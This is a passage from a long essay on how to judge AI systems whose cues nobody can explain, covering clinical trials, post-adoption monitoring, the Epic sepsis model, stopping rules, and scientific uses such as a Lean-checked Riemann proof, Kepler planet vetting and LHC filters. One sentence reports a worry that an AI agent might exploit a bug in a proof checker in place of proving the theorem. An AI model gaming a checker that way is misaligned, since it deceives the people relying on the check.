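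Of the 86 trials, 81% had a favourable main result, and AI did significantly worse than clinicians in only one. This success rate probably overstates AI's benefit, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials, 63% of these took place at a single centre, and the median trial had just 359 patients. More than half measured diagnostic performance, such as how many growths doctors found, rather than what happened to patients.

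Later reviews found similar results. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson, 2026) covers 31 trials, of which 71% reported a significant benefit, mostly on intermediate steps in care. In its pooled trials of ECG networks for detecting heart failure, detection was 22% higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 30% lower to more than twice as high. Results varied so much between trials that a hospital can learn little from the average about what to expect. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* rates all six of the randomised trials it covers as raising some concerns about bias.

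Taj and colleagues found four studies in which AI decision support seemed to reduce deaths, but only the mortality trial from Taiwan was randomised. In one of the others, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the AI's alert within three hours. Prompt confirmation may have helped, but it may also have been more common on well-staffed wards or for patients whose illness was easy to recognise.

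Even in a good trial, better decisions may not lead to better outcomes. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinicians to use their usual records system with or without a language model that suggested diagnoses and treatments and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. Experienced clinicians who didn't know which records involved AI judged the treatment plans made with AI to be better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

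Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so there is little room for improvement and any improvement is hard to detect. If the tool reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing it, and more if it randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Kenyan result therefore rules out a large short-term benefit but not a small one. The tool also gave its suggestions in words, which clinicians could assess and reject. A trial of a hidden cue would have no equivalent of the expert panel, because nobody can judge from the trace whether the doctor was right to act.

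### What a successful trial leaves open

A trial can succeed even if the system relies on a shortcut. Suppose the network in the mortality trial had partly learned to recognise the portable ECG machine that staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Alerts about those patients might well save lives, and the trial would correctly show a benefit. But as with the bedside X-rays, this shortcut would be useless at a hospital that uses the same type of machine for every patient.

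Updates raise a similar difficulty, because a trial's result applies only to the version the researchers tested. Developers could run a new version on the ECGs stored from the trial. If it flagged nearly the same patients, the result would probably carry over. If it flagged different patients, the records of the usual-care group could show whether those patients were at high risk, but not whether an alert would have helped them.

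Even large trials contain few people from small groups. If a heart condition affected one patient in 100, about 226 of EAGLE's patients would have had it. At its usual rate, the network would have flagged about 14 of them, or seven in each arm of the trial. The alerts could be useless or harmful for these patients without visibly affecting the overall result. Researchers could test the network's accuracy on stored ECGs from many more people with the condition, but this wouldn't show how doctors would treat those patients.

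Trials that count diagnoses also have trouble with *overdiagnosis*, which means finding disease that would never have caused the patient any trouble. Working back from MASAI's figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown themselves before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have appeared, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

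Sensitivity can't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success. Somewhat reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in *in situ* ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Longer follow-up would help more. If the extra cancers would have been found later anyway, the AI group should have correspondingly fewer cancers in later years, provided both groups are screened the same way from then on.

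The same question applies to the extra diagnoses in EAGLE and DULCE, since many of those patients had no symptoms. Counting deaths from any cause avoids it, because finding harmless disease can't lower the death rate.

### When a full trial is unnecessary

Researchers can sometimes show that a system saves lives without counting deaths. Another Taiwanese trial tested an ECG alert for a type of heart attack in which a major artery is blocked. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without. Doctors have good evidence that reopening the artery sooner improves survival. A hospital can therefore reasonably conclude that the alert helps, as long as false alarms don't send many people for procedures they don't need.

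Sometimes even a small randomised trial is unnecessary. If an AI is only meant to help radiologists read images more accurately, Han and colleagues suggest that a paired study may be more suitable. In such a study, researchers compare results with and without AI on the same patients, which removes any difference between the groups. This design doesn't work for bowel growths, because doctors usually remove them as soon as they find them and so can't repeat the examination.

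Older drug trials found that treating weak hearts delays heart failure and reduces deaths. Thao and colleagues combined that evidence with the extra diagnoses in EAGLE to estimate the long-term benefit. They assumed that 9.8% of untreated patients would develop heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of treated ones. The estimated gain was equivalent to about five days of healthy life per person, averaged over everyone who had an ECG, most of whom had healthy hearts. The cost was about $28,000 for each healthy year gained.

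This kind of calculation is reasonable if the patients the network finds receive the treatment and benefit from it as much as those in the drug trials did. That is as uncertain here as it was for DULCE. But doctors can use the ultrasound, like DULCE's blood test, to confirm the condition before they treat it, however the network detected it.

The alert in the mortality trial allowed no such shortcut, because "high risk of dying within 90 days" doesn't name a disease. Doctors had no confirmatory test to order and no treatment that earlier trials had shown to help. The researchers could find out whether the alert would help only by telling some doctors and not others, then comparing how many of their patients died.

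## Monitoring after adoption

The Taiwanese mortality trial measured the effect of the alerts given the patients, machines and doctors at the time. All of these can change after a hospital adopts a network, for instance when it buys a new ECG machine or starts prescribing a new drug.

Radiologists would soon notice if mammogram software began marking healthy tissue, but a flag from the liver network looks the same whether or not the network still works. Although follow-up tests would reveal extra false alarms, a few more would hardly stand out, because more than nine in ten flagged patients in DULCE received no diagnosis of advanced disease. Missed cases would be even harder to notice.

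The hospital therefore has to measure what users can't see. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 publications on how to do this. Two thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and only nine reported that a clinic had tested or adopted the method. The one official guideline among them seemed to assume that a hospital can easily find out the correct answer for every patient.

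### Signals a hospital can watch

| Signal | How soon it responds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages and the type of machine | Within days | A change in how the cue relates to the disease |
| Flag rate | Days to weeks | A modest rise in missed cases |
| Calibration | When outcomes arrive | Errors in different groups that cancel out |
| Confirmed outcomes | Months to years | Cases among people nobody tested |

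Hospitals often track inputs with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its expected range. With an unexplained cue, nobody knows which measurements to plot. If a hospital knew that the liver network relied on QTc, it could watch for new prescriptions of drugs that lengthen it. Without that knowledge, it can only track general features, such as age and electrical noise, so many alarms will be irrelevant and a change that does affect the network may trigger none. Andersen and colleagues describe one method that partly avoids this problem by tracking numbers the network computes internally, so nobody has to name the important features in advance.

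Inputs can also stay the same while their meaning changes. When the toxic factory in Véliz and colleagues' example closes, the patients' addresses stay the same but no longer predict severe cancer. The reverse happens too. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) examined chest X-rays from when COVID-19 appeared and found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed.

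The flag rate would have exposed the Toronto kidney network's failure within a day, because the network flagged everyone. Smaller failures barely change the flag rate. Suppose a network screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 are ill, and flags 40 of them along with 995 of the healthy. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would flag 1,030 people instead of 1,035.

A change in the flag rate is also hard to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients with an alert from a sepsis model rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the researchers didn't measure whether the alerts were still accurate. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.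 Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts.

The simplest way to check calibration is to compare the number of cases the model predicted with the number the hospital found. These totals can match exactly even if the model overstates the risk for one group and understates it for another. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that calibration tended to drift early as systems deteriorated, and recommends checking it regularly instead of relying on AUROC or alert counts. It also reports that data on how staff worked with a system tracked deterioration more consistently than changes in the patient population did.

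Some monitors warn about individual cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a second system that alerts radiologists when they should have less confidence in the main model's output, so that they can look at the image again. A doctor with a flagged heart trace would gain less from looking again, but could order another recording.

### Late and missing outcomes

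The bowel-cancer model predicts survival over five years, so a hospital that waited for confirmed outcomes could use a failing model for five years before finding out. One remedy is to check an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests testing a model of 30-day survival on how well it predicts survival to day five. If those early predictions get worse, something has probably gone wrong, but even if they don't, the model may have become worse at predicting later deaths.

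For the liver network, the outcome is often missing because doctors mostly test the people it flags. In the example of 10,000 people, suppose tests confirm all 40 cases the network flagged, and two of the ten it missed are found in some other way. The records will show that the network caught 40 of 42 cases, or 95%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. If its true sensitivity fell to 70% and the same share of missed cases were found, the records would still show 92%.

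### Successful alerts can make a model look worse

Alerts can also prevent the event they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and a steroid, so the blood pressure never falls and the warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents half of the events among them (invented figures).

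| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among 900 unflagged patients | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model is as good as before, but its positive predictive value appears to have halved because treatment spared 20 patients from harm. If the treatment prevented every event among flagged patients, the apparent sensitivity would be zero. Ansari, Baur and Admon call treatments that distort the measurements in this way "confounding medical interventions" in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). In one of their simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was, and positive predictive value about 65% lower. The share of unflagged patients who stay well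 is unaffected, as long as the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

To correct the figures, a hospital has to add the prevented events back in. Ansari and colleagues estimate the number of prevented events from how much the treatment lowers the risk and how many more patients receive it after adoption. In the example, adding back 20 events restores the 40% and the 80%. The method worked well in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully verify the assumptions behind such estimates.

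This bias affects predictions more than diagnoses, because a blood test can still find a scarred liver after a model flags the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses the opposite danger. If doctors withheld intensive care from patients a model predicted would die, more of those patients would die and the model would look accurate. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a rise or fall in accuracy is good or bad without knowing how doctors responded to the flags.

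### Random checks, fixed test sets and withheld alerts

A hospital can find missed cases by testing a random sample of unflagged people, but for rare conditions this reveals only large failures. In the example of 10,000 people, testing 1,000 of the unflagged would find about one case on average if the network's sensitivity were 80%, about two if it were 70%, and about five if the network had become worthless. Testing more people with scores just below the cut-off would probably find more cases per test, but some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a network that can no longer detect its cue may give ill people very low scores.

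A fixed test set is a set of stored cases with known answers that the hospital runs through the system after every update. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes similar regular checks that become less frequent for devices that prove stable. A fixed set can show that an update has changed the software's outputs, but because it reuses stored ECG traces, it cannot show the effect of a new ECG machine or a new drug.

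Withholding alerts from a random group of patients solves the problem of prevented events, because doctors treat that group as they would have without the model. It also protects later versions of the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* gives the example of QRISK3, a British model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the risk. If developers retrained the model on those patients, it would underestimate similar patients' risk.

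The same paper compares three ways to choose the patients whose alerts are withheld. A simple random sample gives the most reliable figures, but patients don't consent to it. Withholding alerts from whole hospitals or districts lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where people live. Volunteers can consent, but they tend to differ from other patients. Withholding a warning of imminent death may be indefensible under any of these methods, but withholding a flag that prompts a routine blood test is easier to defend, especially if the hospital tests those patients later.

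### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a network's sensitivity was 80% at adoption, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if it falls to 70%. (This chance is called the *power* of the test.) The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With these figures,

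n = [1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.458]² / 0.10² ≈ 137.

If one person in 200 has the disease, the hospital must screen about 27,400 people to reach 137 cases. The last column of the table assumes it screens 10,000 people a year.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | People screened | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 27,400 | 2.7 years |
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 7,200 | 9 months |
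| 80% to 50% | 17 | 3,400 | 4 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the hospital finds every case, including those the network missed, and knows the original 80% exactly. If the 80% came from a sample the same size as the new one, each would need about 293 cases. The hospital would have to screen ten times as many people to test a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, or if it withheld alerts from a tenth of patients and counted only those. Testing every month doesn't help much, because twelve tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

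A single hospital can therefore notice a collapse in sensitivity within months, but may not detect a slow decline before the system is replaced. To detect a slow decline, hospitals have to combine their results, which works only if they use the same version of the system in a similar way. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) explores a shared monitoring service, so far only in computer simulations. Combined figures could hide a failure at one hospital with a new machine, so each hospital still has to monitor its own inputs and how often the system flags a case.

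### The Epic sepsis model

Monitoring is easier when the condition is common. At the University of Michigan's hospital, patients developed sepsis in about 7% of stays, so 137 cases would accumulate in under three weeks. Yet hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model that turned out to work poorly at Michigan.

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were identified by the model and had not received antibiotics promptly. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

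This was probably not a decline. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

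The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is simple enough for its makers to understand. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. Someone at a hospital who knew this might have suspected the shortcut at once, but the model was proprietary. A silent trial with a sound definition of sepsis would also have exposed the problem, even if nobody had seen the inputs.

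Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the first version's at every site. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The cut-off needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so one that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

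Those accuracy figures could be too high, because the researchers defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place such orders. The researchers found it reassuring that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch.

The result also depends on what counts as a prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when it counts each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counts each score separately. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

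In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Evidently, some hospitals keep using a system even after researchers publish evidence that it works poorly.

### Doctors' skills after AI

If a network fails, patients depend on what doctors can do without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

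A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

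The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital whose AI suddenly broke down. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study of trainees, found better results in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI.

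Endoscopists can see growths themselves and could lose that skill, but cardiologists never knew how to read cirrhosis from a heart trace. Family doctors, however, could stop suspecting liver disease in patients who drink heavily or have diabetes if they come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. A hospital could check for this by comparing how often doctors order liver tests for unflagged high-risk patients before and after adoption.

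### What US and EU rules require

The main duties of the EU's AI Act don't yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying them are in force. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices. EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

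| | US device rules | EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The FDA can order more for certain devices. | Developers collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Hospitals monitor its operation. |
| Updates | Significant changes need a new FDA review, unless the FDA has authorised a plan for them. | Substantial changes need a new assessment, unless the developer specified them at the outset. |
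| Transparency | Labelling covers the intended use, directions and warnings. | Users can interpret the output, and instructions state the accuracy and known risks. |
| Human oversight | No general requirement | Trained people can overrule or stop the system. |
| Explanation of the cue | No general requirement | No general requirement |

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that the FDA and European authorities stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify methods for detecting a decline in a model's performance. Hospitals can't rely on injury reports to detect it when a cue is hidden. If the liver network misses a patient whose disease appears three years later, the doctor is unlikely to connect the disease to the network's error.

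The closest the AI Act comes to requiring an explanation is its rule that users must be able to interpret a system's output. How much this requires is debatable, but a developer could probably comply by telling doctors what a flag means, how often it is right and for which patients, without knowing which feature of the trace produced it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges that people often can't find out why an AI system made a particular prediction.

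The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed uses such as emergency triage, not to every medical device. A patient could learn that a score put someone else ahead in the queue without learning what the score detected.

### Stopping rules

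A *stopping rule* states in advance what result will make a hospital pause, restrict or withdraw a system. Without one, the people who chose the system can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad month, as they could have for the rise in sepsis alerts. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends having both stopping rules and a person responsible for monitoring. That person needs the authority to switch off the alerts the same day.

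The rules should follow from the threshold for the action that a flag triggers. In the earlier blood-test example, 10% of flagged people are ill if the cue holds, and the test is worthwhile as long as at least 4% are. The clinic could adopt rules like these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The weekly flag rate doubles or halves | Pause the alerts and check the machines and files. |
| An update changes the flags on a fixed test set | Go back to the old version until someone has tested the new one. |
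| Of the last 200 flagged patients tested, ten or fewer are ill | Pause the alerts and investigate. |
| Random checks find five or more cases among 1,000 unflagged people | Stop using low scores to skip other tests. |

The third rule has a less than 1% chance of pausing a network that still works in any one batch of 200. If the true share had fallen to 4%, the rule would catch the problem in about four batches out of five. A clinic could miss fewer failures by raising the limit above ten, but it would then pause working networks more often.

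After a pause, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends a simple recalibration first, then retraining if necessary. Recalibration can correct probabilities that have become too high or too low, but it can't restore a cue that a new machine has filtered out. Retraining might, but the new network may rely on a different cue, so the hospital should run another silent trial before turning the alerts back on.

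A paused network can keep scoring patients in the background. The hospital then gets accuracy figures that the alerts haven't distorted, and it can see how many cases doctors find without them. If doctors find far fewer than they did with the alerts, the pause is delaying some patients' diagnoses, and the hospital should weigh that when it decides how much evidence to require before restarting.

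## Unexplained cues in science

A scientist who follows a network's bad suggestion mostly loses time, provided someone tests the suggestion before anyone relies on it, whereas a hospital that turns a failing network back on may harm patients. How much evidence an unexplained cue needs in science therefore depends on how researchers use it.

Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which researchers come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it fitted their experiments, and nobody had to show that Kekulé's daydreams were reliable.

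Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque network can play the same role as the daydream. Its output points researchers towards a hypothesis, which they establish by other means, so the network's opacity has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is justified. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the outputs themselves as findings.

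### Knots and aftershocks

Duede's first case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as the volume of the space around it, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. Some had imagined that the two kinds were connected, but nobody had a precise idea how.

In 2021 a team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably some connection to find. The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and three inputs stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They built unusual knots that broke the first guess, revised it, and proved the following for every knot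 K of a large class:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the surrounding space gets, and c is a constant. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and the knot's geometry limits the error. The network plays no part in the proof. If the network had picked up a quirk of the training examples, the mathematicians would presumably have failed to find a proof and moved on.

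Someone could object that measuring the inputs' influence already partly explained the network. Duede replies that people understood the inputs from the start and could have found the important ones by trying combinations. This reply seems right about justification, although the partial explanation clearly made the lead easier to follow.

In the second case, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur in the year after a large earthquake. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that a theory revised to include these quantities can be justified without relying on the network, because it agrees with basic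 physics and predicts better than the old one.

A better forecast is weaker support than a proof, however. The researchers picked the three quantities because they matched the network's predictions, so if the network relied on a shortcut in the earthquake records, the revised theory could depend on it too. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two fitted parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. The network showed that the old theory could be much improved, but it takes new earthquakes or experiments on rock to show that any particular replacement is right.

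### A proof that nobody can fully explain

Mathematicians can check a proof completely without knowing where it came from. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

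Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a four-question guide to judging such code, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions for Alpöge's proof.

| Question | What people checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
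| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several others, written separately, accepted every step. |

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate run of the main checks on another university's computers. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker found no errors in all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them.

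None of this involved asking why Claude proposed the ideas in the proof. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) explains that nobody needs to ask, because the knowledge rests on the proof-checker, which people understand, and not on the language model.

Trust in a formal proof now depends on the checker and the statement being proved. In 2026, people using AI found several bugs in Lean's checker and its rivals, and some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says this worry has so far been theoretical. Breitner nevertheless wrote a checker and a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result. This checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's code.

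A wrong statement is harder for software to catch than a wrong proof. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct and compiles. It is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. Anyone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought the check covered the whole answer.

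The checks can't give anyone an understanding of the proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen assumptions it did not prove outright. The lack of an explanation matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere, but it gives them no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

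### When the model is the instrument

Outside mathematics, nobody has a checker like Lean, and sometimes researchers don't plan to check the outputs individually. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of nearly 200,000 stars to detect the small, regular dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. In 2021, a NASA team used a neural network called ExoMiner to move 301 objects from the list of candidates to the list of accepted planets, without observing them again. The network's classifications became data for other astronomers, who might use the list to estimate how common planets are.

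The same AI prediction of a protein's shape can play either role. Duede cites such predictions as outputs that people treat as findings, while Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, lists them among the uses in which someone checks the result independently. Each description fits some biologists. A biologist who makes the protein and examines it is using the prediction as a lead, while one who takes the shape from a database and designs a drug around it is using the model as an instrument.

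Blind prediction contests are one way to test such an instrument. Every two years the organisers of CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction, give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers or adjust it after seeing them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and scientists informally regard about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. But the contest covers only proteins whose shape a laboratory can determine, and nobody will ever check most of the more than 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's public database.

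### Planting signals in the data

Researchers can also create test cases with known answers by adding artificial signals to real data. Susan Thompson and colleagues did this for the final Kepler catalogue, published in 2018, which lists 4,034 planet candidates. A program called the Robovetter decided which dips in starlight counted as candidates. Unlike ExoMiner, it followed rules written by people, but the test would work the same way for a neural network.

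The team added artificial dips to the recordings and counted how many the Robovetter accepted to measure its *completeness*, which is much the same as sensitivity. As negative controls, they made one version with the recordings upside down, so that every real dip became a rise, and another with the data shuffled, so that real dips no longer recurred regularly. They used the false alarms in these controls to estimate the catalogue's *reliability*, the share of its candidates that were not just noise, which resembles positive predictive value.

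| Candidates | Completeness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits shorter than 100 days | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| Weak signals, orbits of 200–500 days, Sun-like stars | 76.7% | 50.5% |

About half of the candidates in the second row are noise, so an astronomer should look for other evidence before pointing a telescope at one of them. But astronomers can still use the group to estimate roughly how many real signals there are, even though nobody knows which candidates are real. About 50.5 of every 100 candidates are real, and the Robovetter accepts only 76.7% of the real signals that reach it, so the true number of real signals is about 50.5 / 0.767, or 66. For this count, accurate estimates of the error rates matter more than low error rates.

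Organisers can hide planted signals from the analysts too. In September 2010 a few members of the teams searching for gravitational waves secretly moved their detectors' mirrors to imitate the collision of two collapsed stars. Their colleagues soon noticed the signal, estimated that noise would produce one like it about once in 7,000 years, and had drafted a paper by March 2011, when they learned that it was fake. The exercise tested people's judgement as well as the software. (Auditors of AI systems plant misbehaviour in models for similar reasons.)

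All of these tests require people to know what a real signal looks like. Astronomers can calculate the dip that a planet of a given size would cause, but nobody could plant the signs of cirrhosis in a heart trace, because nobody knows what the liver network detects there. Researchers could take a mathematical model of the heart and change the features known to go with cirrhosis, but if the network relied on something else, it would miss the artificial cases while still finding real ones. The opposite error is also possible, because a network trained on simulated signals may learn to recognise some trace of the simulation and so find planted signals better than real ones.

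It is safer to test an unexplained cue on known real cases than on artificial ones. Particle physicists find such cases using the Z boson, a particle that sometimes decays into two muons. If one muon is enough to make the detector's filter record the collision, physicists can check whether the filter would also have caught the other. This lets them measure the filter's sensitivity to real muons without a simulation, but they can't use it to measure sensitivity to particles that nobody has ever seen.

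### Collisions that nobody recorded

At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, too often to store data from every crossing. In the CMS experiment, a first filter has about four millionths of a second to decide whether to keep a crossing, and it passes on roughly 100,000 a second. Another filter cuts these to a few thousand a second at most. In 2024 CMS began using a neural network called AXOL1TL in the first filter to save collisions that look unusual, in case they contain something that physicists haven't thought of.

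If the Robovetter makes a mistake, astronomers can run a better program on the same recordings years later, but physicists can't re-examine a collision that their filter discarded. They can repeat the experiment with a new filter, but only while the collider is running, and they lose whatever the old filter threw away, possibly without finding out that they lost anything.

Saving a random sample of all crossings helps physicists check how a filter handles common events. Suppose they keep one crossing in a million, and a new particle appears in 1,000 crossings a year (invented figures). The sample would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of those 1,000 crossings. The filter could therefore discard every example of the new particle without the random checks revealing it.

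A learned filter should need less justification when it saves collisions that the conventional filters would have dropped. Its mistakes then waste storage and some of the experiment's limited recording capacity. If it replaced the conventional filters, its mistakes could make physicists miss discoveries. The difference resembles that in medicine between using a flag to order an extra test and using a low score to skip one. AXOL1TL works alongside the conventional filters, so physicists have reason to use it even though they can't say in advance what it will find.

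### Whether test accuracy is enough

Scorzato argues that no amount of success on test data can establish that a model is reliable, because any set of data is compatible with infinitely many models that make different predictions about the next case. To estimate how wrong a prediction might be, scientists have to make assumptions about which models are serious alternatives and whether future data will resemble past data. More testing can't remove the need for these assumptions. Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

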